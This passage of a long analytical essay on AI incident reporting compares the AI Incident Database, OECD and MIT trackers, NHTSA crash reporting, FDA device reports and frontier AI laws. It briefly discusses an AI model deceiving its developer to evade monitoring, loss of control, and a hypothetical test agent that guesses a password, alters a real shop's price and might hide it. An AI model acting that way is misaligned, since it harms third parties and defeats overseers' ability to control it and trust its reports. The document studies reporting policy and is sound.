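AI developers have an advantage over the designers of the first aviation scheme, because they don't have to rely only on people's willingness to report. Software can count refused commands and rejected payments, as radar counts close approaches. People would still have to report cases like the nurse's, in which the log contains no sign that anything was wrong.

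### Volume, liability and Heinrich's ratio

One objection is that nobody could read all the reports. *Proliferation of voluntarily-submitted safety information*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, warns that as the volume of information grows, the share that is useful shrinks. In Washington, for example, controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports in eleven years, and 90 of them, about one in 1,900, concerned close calls between helicopters and airplanes.

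Most near misses only need to be counted. Analysts used two distance limits to narrow 15,214 close approaches to the 85 closest. An AI company could similarly have its staff read only the refused commands that would have deleted data outside the agent's own working folder. The rule for selecting them has to be objective, though, and someone has to check what it leaves out.

Liability is harder to deal with. A company that records a near miss creates evidence that it knew about the hazard, which a plaintiff or regulator may use after a later accident, so the company may prefer not to look for near misses. Aviation addressed this by offering limited immunity and sending the reports to an agency that doesn't punish anyone, and American railways have since adopted a similar scheme with NASA's help. However, the FAA's immunity applies to its own enforcement, not to lawsuits. It may also be hard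 to hide a reporter's identity in AI, since only a few companies build the most capable models and a detailed account could reveal which one was involved.

Strong confidentiality protections for reporters can also prevent outsiders from learning much. Because the pilots' and controllers' voluntary reports were protected, even the NTSB received only general summaries of them after the collision.

The deepest objection is that minor events may have different causes from severe ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the small events would reduce the large ones in proportion. Critics such as Fred Manuele dispute that conclusion, and point out that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's original files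 are unavailable. In 2005 a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overflowed with fuel, and the resulting explosion killed 15 workers. Managers had taken comfort from the site's low injury rate, but the number of slips and falls is a poor guide to the risk of such an overflow.

A hypothetical example shows how a fixed ratio can mislead. Let nₖ be the number of near misses of type k, and cₖ the number of serious accidents that accompany each of them on average. The expected number of accidents is then

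n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + …

Suppose a coding agent has 990 near misses in which it almost overwrites a local file, with c = 0.0001, and 10 in which it almost deletes the customer database, with c = 0.1. We expect about 1.1 serious accidents, nearly all from the second type. If the company halves the number of near misses of the first type, total near misses fall by about 50%, but expected accidents fall by less than 5%.

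Near-miss reporting can be useful even if Heinrich's ratio is wrong, as long as some near misses share a cause with a severe accident and there is a way to tell which ones do. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) compared the causes of injuries, damage and near misses on British railways, and found significantly different proportions for only 3 of 21 types of cause. This supports the idea that these railway incidents have common causes, although the small sample could have hidden real differences.

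The United crew's escape, the damaged O-rings and the close approaches over the Potomac each had the same cause as the disaster that followed. They are well known because investigators looked for earlier warnings after those disasters. Nobody looks back at the many near misses that weren't followed by an accident, so we can't use these three cases to estimate how often a near miss is a real warning.

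For AI agents, engineers can test this more directly. They can restore an isolated copy of the system to the moment before the engineer clicked "deny", approve the command, and see what it deletes. Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 break-in used a similar method. A company could repeat the test across many near misses to estimate which types would have done serious damage, and rank them accordingly. The company would need the agent's full context and the state of the outside system at the moment of the refusal, but OpenTelemetry's default settings don't even keep the text of the command.

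## How public AI incident databases come to hold what they hold

The AI Incident Database is a free online collection of cases in which AI harmed someone or nearly did. Sean McGregor began it as a spreadsheet in 2018 so that AI companies could learn from one another's failures, as airlines do. Unlike air accident investigators, its editors can't demand anyone's logs, and they work mainly from news articles and other public documents. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the contents as "public incidents", as opposed to all the incidents known in the industry.

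The airline's double refund would almost certainly never appear there, even if the airline's staff found it and counted it as an incident.

### From a harm to an entry

Someone first has to notice the harm. This is easy if a scammer phones a mother in her daughter's cloned voice and claims to have kidnapped the daughter, as in one case the editors added in 2026. It is much harder if many people each suffer a small disadvantage. Suppose that hiring software invites 10% of male applicants to an interview but only 9% of equally qualified women. Out of 10,000 women, about 100 miss an interview because of the bias. Each of them gets the same rejection as 9,000 other women, so none of them can tell that bias was the reason. Only someone with the results for all applicants could see it.

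Gradual harms are also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on an AI system rarely produces a single event that anyone could report.

The person who notices the harm must then connect it to AI. One recent entry concerns an allegation that hiring tools from Eightfold secretly scored job applicants. An applicant who never learns of the score has no reason to complain about it. People can also wrongly blame AI, and many of the database's titles call an image or video "purportedly" AI-generated.

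Next, the story has to become public. If an airline loses $300 to its own agent, it has little reason to tell anyone. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a search for misbehaving AI systems in posts on the social network X, notes that confidentiality may prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames the fear of lawsuits as well, which also discourages companies from recording near misses.

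Companies' financial filings don't fill this gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had told American investors. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings at least mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media.

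A journalist must also think the case is worth covering. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) observe in *From Incidents to Insights* that the press favours surprising or controversial events. Someone must then submit the article to the database, and almost all submitted articles are in English.

The Kosovo entries show how much the database's contents can depend on one person. While looking into AI-generated videos around Kosovo's 2026 election, the editor Daniel Atherton began searching the local press, then worked backwards through older stories. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026, and 15 are from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs in a place. Most countries that the English-language press rarely covers have had no such search, so their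 incidents are probably still missing.

Anyone can submit a report, but Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent in only one, a handful had sent in hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors. The database therefore reflects what a few people have time for and find interesting. It has seven entries about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and a small team of editors submitted many of the reports behind entries like these.

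An editor then decides whether to accept the report, applying a growing set of rules. A "plausible argument" that harm occurred is enough. The editors read everything by hand, and *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes their budget as tight, so new cases have to wait. Several important late-July cases involving AI agents missed the cutoff for Atherton's roundup.

Finally, a person or a program labels the incident, for example by type of harm or technical cause. An incident with a missing or wrong label is still in the database, but a researcher who searches by the correct label won't find it. When the database held more than 750 incidents, only 214 had labels from its main scheme for classifying harm, and 188 had labels from its main scheme for technical causes.

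### Incidents, issues and variants

The editors distinguish three categories, including incidents and issues. An incident is an event in which AI allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Unlike the OECD's definition, this one includes near misses, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. An issue is an alleged harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has detected. If a researcher showed that strangers could talk the airline's agent into paying them refunds, but no stranger had tried it, that would be an issue.

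A variant is a further case with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. If a translation program gives thousands of people the same sexist translation, the editors can treat the first case as an incident and the rest as variants. This keeps the database readable, but it means the number of incidents is not the number of times something went wrong. One entry covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake, while crashes involving Tesla cars often have an entry each.

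*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes several difficulties that better rules can reduce but not remove. One is deciding the extent of an incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. It is unclear when the harm began, when it ended, and whether it should count as one incident or one per family.

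Severity is hard to judge when the harm is intangible. If YouTube recommends videos about election fraud to people who already doubt the result, it may harm public debate without clearly harming any particular viewer. In such cases an editor may not know whether harm occurred or was only possible.

The cause is often uncertain too, because it depends on what would have happened without the AI system. The Dutch authorities might have accused some of the same families if officials had chosen them by hand, and nobody can rerun the events to find out.

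Technical detail is usually missing because journalists don't have it. But Paeth and colleagues point out that the developer may not have it either, since customers can modify a system or connect it to others, and logs may be incomplete or destroyed. Even compulsory reporting would therefore leave some gaps.

Even trained people label the same incident differently. The database's scheme for technical causes sensibly addresses this by marking each label as known or potential and storing the text that supports it. A researcher can then count only the known causes and see how much the result changes.

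### How rarely companies respond

The editors have tried to obtain the missing details from companies. Since 2023, they have tagged reports that contain an official response from an AI system's developer or deployer (the organisation that put it to use). To study these responses, Richards and colleagues downloaded the database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and classified every incident by who developed the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. They then read all 638 reports about the 48 incidents that had at least one tagged response, and compared similar incidents with and without responses.

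The editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five were official statements that a company had issued unprompted. The others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist, or recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers. No company appeared to have submitted a response itself.

The five official statements also contained little that another company could use. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages on Twitter in 2016, for example, Microsoft published a blog post that promised to learn from the episode. Richards and colleagues found that none of the statements explained what the company had learned or would do differently. Some companies may have published better responses, but readers of the database can't learn from those that nobody submitted.

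The study also found that large technology companies had developed or deployed the system in 35% of the incidents in the database. In 9.4%, both the developer and the deployer were unknown, and four out of five of those incidents involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of people.

Richards and colleagues also conclude that having an identifiable company to blame doesn't make a response more likely. Incidents in which one organisation both developed and deployed the system made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 29% of those with responses, three times their share of all incidents.

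I think this comparison is weaker than it looks. If nobody knows which company was responsible, no company can respond officially, so the tags on those incidents must record other reactions, mostly public outrage. The 29% is also only about 14 incidents. The low number of official responses is much stronger evidence that companies rarely explain their failures in public.

### Three trackers with overlapping sources

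The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger than the AI Incident Database because it uses software for the work that the database leaves to submitters and editors. The software collects news articles, groups those about the same event, and generates a summary and a classification. A tracker at MIT takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and runs a language model over the reports to label each incident's type and rate its severity in ten categories of harm.

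| Tracker | Source | Who selects and labels | Latest count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Public reports, mostly news, that people submit | Editors select; people and software label | Incident numbers up to 1618 (July 2026), 6,173 reports (May 2026) |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Software | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database's reports | A language model labels | No separate count |

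The report count comes from McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*.

The OECD's total includes hazards, and its software applies that label broadly. In November 2026 it classified as hazards both a forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre components. The software also makes mistakes. In its summary of a warning by the police commissioner of Hyderabad, India, it wrote that AI-assisted attacks had resulted in significant fraud, but in the explanation below, it classified the event as a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred yet.

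Allmendinger and colleagues used language models to screen the OECD's entries for actual harm and merged the duplicates. They also used two smaller databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (another public collection of news reports about AI). They found 9,001 incidents, of which 2,872 were in at least one of the smaller databases. The other 6,129 were only in the OECD's database and made up about a third of its entries at the time.

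Together, the two smaller databases contain 32% of the incidents recorded in at least one of the three. Their share of all AI incidents must be lower, because some incidents are in none of the three. The 32% is approximate, since the AI Incident Database's editors might have rejected some events that the language models accepted.

Ezell and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both draw on news articles, so both miss incidents that the news doesn't cover. Agreement between them therefore doesn't show that either is complete. Suppose 1,000 failures occur, newspapers cover 50, and each of two trackers independently picks up 40 of those. We would expect 32 to be in both, so each tracker would contain 80% of the other's incidents. Both would look nearly complete, but each would have missed 960 of the 1,000 failures. If most of the 50 are deepfake scams, both trackers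 will also show deepfake scams as the most common problem, even if another problem is more common among the 1,000. For the same reason, researchers can estimate the number of unrecorded incidents from the overlap between lists only if the lists are reasonably independent.

The MIT tracker can't confirm the AI Incident Database's coverage, because it contains the same reports, but it can help to check the labels. According to MIT, its model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The model is therefore useful for labelling thousands of reports consistently, though consistent labels could still share the same mistakes.

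### What a rising count can show

The AI Incident Database had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to figures from Stanford University's AI Index that Globaia reproduces. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that the number rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that such a count mixes three things:

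recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × chance that a harm becomes a recorded incident

Suppose the number of recorded incidents rises by 50% in a year in which AI use doubles. If the chance of recording a harm stays the same, harms per use have fallen by 25%. If that chance halves, harms per use have risen by 50%. We therefore can't tell from the count alone whether AI is becoming safer.

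For most AI systems, nobody outside the company knows how often they are used. Self-driving cars are an exception because their operators count miles. McGregor's presentation uses them as an example of a technology that is spreading while becoming safer per mile. The number of crashes in a database could rise even as each journey became less dangerous.

The chance of recording a harm changes too, and aviation shows how far news coverage can diverge from the number of incidents. In *Mediatization and the Disproportionate Attention to Negative News*, van der Meer, Kroon and colleagues analysed coverage of aviation incidents from 1991 to 2015 and found that incidents declined while media attention relative to their number increased. Changes in how much people flew followed the coverage, not the number of incidents. Kolomiiets cites a finding that news attention per fatal accident rose between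 1996 and 2017, even though accidents became rarer.

A list that counts each crash once doesn't grow when more articles cover the same crash. Nearly every fatal airliner crash makes the news, so a list of those would still have shown the decline. A list built from news is more likely to mislead about minor events that newspapers used to ignore. If such events became half as common but three times as likely to make the news, the list would show a 50% increase.

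For AI, the bias could run in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI leads to more reports, but that each failure may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that underreporting is probably the larger effect, but doesn't measure this. Some evidence suggests that journalists' interests shift. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, found that robot accidents were prominent in the database's reports until 2018 and much less so afterwards, while reports about chatbots surged in 2023. New reports fell in 2022 only because the database collected fewer that year.

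The editors' own work affects the count as well. The database added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, according to an earlier roundup (Atherton, 2025), and 148 from May to July 2026. The 15 entries from Kosovo account for about a third of that increase. Roughly a third of the 148 entries concern events from before 2026, so a chart by date of entry would show them in the wrong year. A chart by date of event avoids this, but the counts for its latest years will keep growing as editors add older cases.

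According to the OECD monitor's website, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention. Using a share corrects for the growth in AI news, but not for the growth in AI use. News about many product launches would lower the share even if harm did not fall.

Counting the people affected instead of the entries can make the problem worse. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which an AI system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations. Six of the 12 were about individuals, so nearly all of those conversations must come from broader entries, one of which draws on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The increase is probably due more to a company publishing a number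 than to a change in how chatbots behaved.

A database count can still support some conclusions. Mengesha and colleagues use it as a lower bound on total harm, which is reasonable as long as someone removes allegations found to be false. They also argue that trends are more reliable than totals if the biases stay stable. That condition is hard to meet while public interest in AI is changing quickly. It is easiest to meet for events that nearly always make the news, such as a death in a self-driving taxi, because the chance of recording them is already close to 100% and can't rise much.

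### The case for an incomplete catalogue

The database's defenders say it can be useful without measuring rates. McGregor argues that without a shared record of failures, "every product team starts from zero". A hospital considering an AI navigation system for surgery can read about a patient who allegedly suffered a stroke after surgeons used one, and can ask the manufacturer about it without knowing how often this happens.

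A catalogue can include a common type of failure even if each case has a very low chance of being recorded. As with a sampled log, if that chance is 0.001 and the failure happens 5,000 times, the probability that at least one case is recorded is over 99%. A count based on the catalogue would still be about a thousand times too low. If the chance is practically zero, as it may be for the biased hiring software, even a very common failure can be missing.

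Critics reply that engineers need to know why a system failed, and that news articles rarely explain this. Richards and colleagues agree, and suggest that the database is now more useful as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers react to AI failures. They mention one study that drew 24 sources of risk from reports about a fatal self-driving car crash. But official investigators had published detailed findings about that crash, and most incidents in the database have no such findings.

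I find the defenders' case convincing as long as people use the database only as a catalogue, but its founder doesn't always do so. In the essay arguing for a shared record, McGregor also calls the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms" and notes that The Guardian used its analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". Deepfake fraud may well be that common, but it is also much more likely to enter the database than a biased rejection letter, because its victims usually discover that they have lost money and many learn that the voice or video was fake. A company that decided which risks to test for by counting entries would probably spend too much time on deepfakes and too little on its hiring software.

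## What mandatory incident reports capture

A law can require a company to report a failure that no journalist would write about. Which failures are recorded depends on how the law defines an incident, what the company knows, and which fields the report form contains. American carmakers have had to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and makers of medical devices have had a similar duty for decades. Developers of the most capable AI models came under such a duty only in 2026.

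### Which car crashes count

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports from 106 named companies under its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving under at least some conditions. A Level 2 system, which millions of private cars have, steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

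NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on June 16, 2025. In May 2026, NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it would keep the order unchanged for now and planned to turn it into a regulation.

A crash is reportable only if it happens on a public road and the system was on at some point from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch it on also counts. The crash must involve a physical impact and at least an allegation of damage or injury, but the company's own vehicle doesn't have to hit anything. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the driver behind swerves into a wall, the company has to report the crash because the robotaxi contributed to it.

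| Worst result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, trip to hospital for treatment, airbag deployment, or impact with a pedestrian or cyclist | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage over $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
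| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |
| Near miss without any impact | No report | No report |

NHTSA added the $1,000 rule to filter out crashes in which someone else bumps into a stationary vehicle. The agency acknowledges that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stopped, and notes that companies must still report the severe cases. But if a software update made robotaxis stop in awkward places, the first signs would probably be minor bumps from behind, and NHTSA might receive no reports until one caused an injury or more expensive damage.

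A change in the reporting threshold can also look like a change in safety. Before June 2025, companies had to report a Level 2 crash if a vehicle needed towing, even if nothing worse had happened. They no longer do, so a fall in Level 2 reports after that date may reflect the new rule rather than safer cars. The change is easy to overlook, and a 2026 NTSB crash report still lists towing among the Level 2 criteria.

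The 2025 amendment also stopped requiring companies to file monthly reports when they had nothing to report. That saved work, but an empty report meant that someone at the company had confirmed there were no reportable crashes. Now a company that files nothing may have had no reportable crashes or may not have checked.

### Fields that companies can keep confidential

Anyone can download crash data from NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The files include the company, the vehicle's make and model, the month, the road conditions, what the vehicle collided with, whether the police investigated, and a written narrative of the crash.

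Companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions the company designed the system for, such as certain roads or weather), and the narrative. In the narrative, the company must mark the specific passages it considers confidential. NHTSA still receives all of this, but the public sees a redaction notice unless the agency's chief counsel rejects the claim.

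Outsiders would need these fields to understand why a crash happened. The version could show that a problem began with an update, as with the airline's refund agent. The design domain shows whether the system was operating where it was supposed to. Without the narrative, a researcher may know that a robotaxi hit a cyclist but not which of them turned first. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA replies that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, and that it has limited confidentiality claims to these three fields.

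### Why better telemetry produces more reports

A company's duty to report a crash begins when it receives notice, so it has no duty to report crashes it never hears about. The order defines notice broadly, so an unverified customer complaint or a news story is enough. A company that withholds a report can face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Telemetry, the data that a vehicle sends to its maker, affects how many crashes the maker reports. Robotaxis usually record and transmit a lot of data. A privately owned Level 2 car may send little, and its maker may learn of a crash only if the owner calls and mentions that the driver-assistance system was on. NHTSA warns that a maker with advanced telemetry may report more crashes than a maker without it simply because it learns of more of them.

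Two fatal crashes in 2024 show how this happens. On March 3, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car on a highway in Philadelphia at 72 mph, and two people died. About two seconds later, the Ford started an automatic emergency call, with a recorded message that it had been in a frontal crash and its airbags had deployed. The call data did not include whether driver assistance was on. The last entry received by a separate Ford programme, which collected data on drivers' attention, was from 23 seconds before the impact and showed the car in hands-free mode.

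Together, these two records contained most of what Ford needed to recognise a reportable crash. But Ford learned of the crash only a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. According to Consumer Reports, Ford learned of the other crash, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks after it happened.

Ford submitted 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. The source is known for 24 of them, and in 16 of those it was the driver or the driver's representative. Ford listed telemetry as the source for only two, and the description of one shows that the driver reported it. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) concludes that NHTSA's database probably doesn't reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes. It recommends that NHTSA require new cars with these systems to notify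 the manufacturer of any reportable crash.

Consumer Reports would go further and require companies to find and report crashes whenever they have the technical means to monitor their vehicles. Under the current rule, a manufacturer can make its record look better by collecting less crash data. NHTSA considered comments on the definition of notice and kept it.

### Why the counts cannot rank companies

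Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive, so the number of reports can't be converted into a rate per vehicle or per mile. In the hypothetical example below, Maker A has good telemetry and a large fleet, while Maker B has poor telemetry and a small one.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles driven with the system on | 1,000 million | 200 million |
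| Crashes that meet the threshold | 100 | 100 |
| True crashes per million miles | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Share of crashes the maker learns of | 90% | 20% |
| Reports | 90 | 20 |
| Reports per million miles | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Maker B's cars crash five times as often per mile as Maker A's, yet Maker A has 4.5 times as many reports in total and about the same number per mile. A fair comparison needs both the miles driven and the share of crashes that each maker learns of. Even that comparison would favour a company that drives mostly on quiet highways over one that drives in city centres.

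Both safety researchers and the industry have complained that the reports omit miles driven. IIHS, an American road safety institute, asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports. Auto Innovators, the carmakers' trade association, wrote that the lack of mileage limits the data's usefulness. Collecting mileage data is feasible. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, pooled mileage from several manufacturers, collected through telemetry and dealer visits. Although the manufacturers' methods varied, the pooled data produced estimates consistent with earlier studies of how well driver assistance works.

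NHTSA declined to require mileage. It says the order is an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can request mileage when it investigates a company. This is reasonable for a regulator looking for individual defects, since one well-described crash can reveal a faulty sensor. But the agency also publishes the reports, and readers can't use them to determine which robotaxi is safest.

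### Medical devices and gradual loss of accuracy

Medical device manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Carmakers don't have to report near misses like these. The FDA reports go into a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

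In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined incident reports on about 950 devices with AI functions that the FDA had authorised between 2010 and 2023. They concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective. According to StarFish Medical, a medical device developer, the study found that most of the reports concerned only two devices and had nothing to do with the AI.

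StarFish Medical takes the concentration of reports in two devices as a sign that AI failures may be underreported. That's possible, but the same pattern could appear even with perfect reporting if hospitals and patients used those two devices far more than the rest, or if the AI in the other devices rarely failed. As with Wald's bombers, we can't tell from the records alone which explanation is right.

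The design of the reporting system is stronger evidence. The FDA defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended. That definition suits a pump that stops or a cable that overheats, but an AI device can become less accurate without breaking. The mix of patients can change (covariate shift), or the same inputs can come to mean something different (concept drift), as when a new virus causes symptoms that used to indicate another disease. StarFish Medical points out that MAUDE has no mechanism for reporting either kind of change.

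Suppose a hospital buys software that detects 90% of tumours on its patients' scans. Over the next three years, the hospital treats more patients whose scans are hard to read, and the software's detection rate falls to 80%. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, it now misses 200 instead of 100. No single miss is clearly a malfunction, because the manufacturer never promised that the software would find every tumour, and a doctor who discovers a miss can't tell whether the software would have missed that tumour three years earlier too.

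The decline is much easier to see in a group of patients. Among 100 confirmed tumours, a hospital should expect about 10 misses at the original detection rate, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3

Twenty misses would be more than three standard deviations above the expected number, a clear warning. But the hospital can discover this only by following up its patients and counting both the tumours the software found and those it missed. A useful report would give the software version, the number of cases checked, and the accuracy at the start and end of the period it covers. A form about one patient and one malfunction has no place for most of this information.

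### Three laws on AI incidents

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. As signed in 2025, it requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The first kind of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single event. The second is losing control of a model, and the third is theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Both count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This kind requires no injury, but deception in a test designed to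 provoke it doesn't count.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was considerably broader than SB 53. Developers would have had to report a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's.

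Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants. Providers must report serious incidents, meaning those in which the system directly or indirectly led to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

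Pustozerova and colleagues note that Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but that the EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. These include the logging duties, so the reporting duty applies well before companies have to keep the records a good report would depend on. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code of practice for that duty recognises that a company can't reconstruct everything about an incident afterwards.

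| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, less for the gravest cases |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York's financial services department | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems |
| Near misses | Only certain deception of the developer | Much as in California | No |
| Use inside the developer | Yes | Yes | Generally not before the system is on the market or in service |
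| Behaviour during evaluations | Yes, except deception the test was designed to provoke | Much as in California | Only in formal real-world trials |

Suppose a developer tests an agent on a copy of an online shop. The agent reaches the real shop by mistake, guesses an employee's password and changes one price. The shop notices the change and corrects the price within an hour.

This is not a critical safety incident under SB 53, because nobody died or was injured, there was no catastrophe, and the agent didn't deceive its developer. If the agent had hidden the change from the developer's monitoring, the developer would have to decide whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The same should be true under the RAISE Act. Article 73 wouldn't apply either, because the agent is not a high-risk system on the European market and the damage is small. If it were such a system and had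 exposed customers' personal data, the developer might have to report a breach of fundamental rights protections.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police would also fall outside all three definitions, since it injured nobody.

NHTSA's rules are much stricter about the nearest equivalent on the road. If a prototype robotaxi knocked over a $50 mailbox on a test drive, its operator would have to report the crash by the middle of the next month, without having to judge whether it indicated a risk of catastrophe. The rules cover prototypes and test drives, and the $1,000 minimum doesn't apply because the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved.

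### How wide the threshold should be

NHTSA's main argument for a narrow threshold is that "fender benders" are less likely to provide information it can act on, a view it reached after reviewing thousands of reports since 2021. It also believes that dropping many of these reports frees its staff to investigate severe crashes. It rejected a proposal to include near misses because this would increase the burden on companies.

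The current reporting burden is modest. NHTSA estimates that each report takes engineers, managers and lawyers about two hours of work in total. The whole programme takes 19,208 hours a year, down from an estimated 31,319 under the earlier rules. That averages about 175 hours for each of the 110 companies, or roughly a month of one person's time.

AI agents could generate far more reports than cars do. Suppose a developer's agents complete 10 million runs a month and do something unauthorised in one in 10,000. At two hours per report, reporting all 1,000 cases would take 2,000 hours a month, the work of about a dozen full-time employees.

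The case for a wider threshold is that much of the useful information comes too late under the frontier AI laws. If an agent breaks into a real shop during a test, the test environment isn't properly isolated and the agent doesn't stop when it should. Both facts matter to other developers before anyone gets hurt. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Their definition of an AI incident also requires consequences such as injury or property loss, so the shop's altered price might not qualify.

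Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose thresholds that fit a policy's purpose, and to replace the measure itself if it stops working. SB 53's definition is sensible for alerting emergency services to a disaster, but it leaves out most of the events relevant to learning how models fail before one occurs.

A wide definition can also be easier to apply. NHTSA made its definition of a crash broad and objective so that companies would make fewer subjective decisions. By contrast, a developer that discovers deception by its own model has to judge whether catastrophic risk is materially higher, and it has commercial reasons to conclude it isn't. A simpler test would be whether the agent gained access to an outside system without permission, although companies and regulators could still disagree about what counts as permission.

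Under a wide threshold, developers could describe serious cases individually and submit monthly totals for the rest, broken down by type and accompanied by the number of runs. NHTSA's monthly reports, by contrast, use the same form as its five-day reports and take just as long to complete. Totals would take less work, and dividing them by the number of runs would show whether unauthorised actions were becoming more frequent. They would reveal little about causes, so a regulator would need the right to request the traces behind any figure that looked odd. Companies could report near misses below the threshold to a confidential voluntary scheme like aviation's.

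Any reporting threshold is also easier to enforce for cars than for AI agents. NHTSA compares companies' reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to check that nothing reportable is missing. A serious crash usually leaves damaged vehicles and witnesses, but when an agent misbehaves inside a company, the only evidence may be in the company's own logs.

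## What systems trained on logs fail to learn

An engineer who reads a log can at least ask what is missing from it, but training just fits the next model to whatever data the log contains.

### Decisions with a known probability

The simplest case is software that picks one action from a short list. Suppose an airline's system offers each customer with a cancelled flight either a seat on the next flight (offer A) or a travel voucher (offer B). For each decision, the log stores the situation, such as the customer's ticket and route, and the action the software chose. It also stores the reward, which is 1 if the customer accepts and 0 otherwise, and the propensity, which is the probability that the software would choose that action. Researchers call such data bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because the log shows the reward only for the chosen action, just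 as a player sees the payout only for the machine they play.

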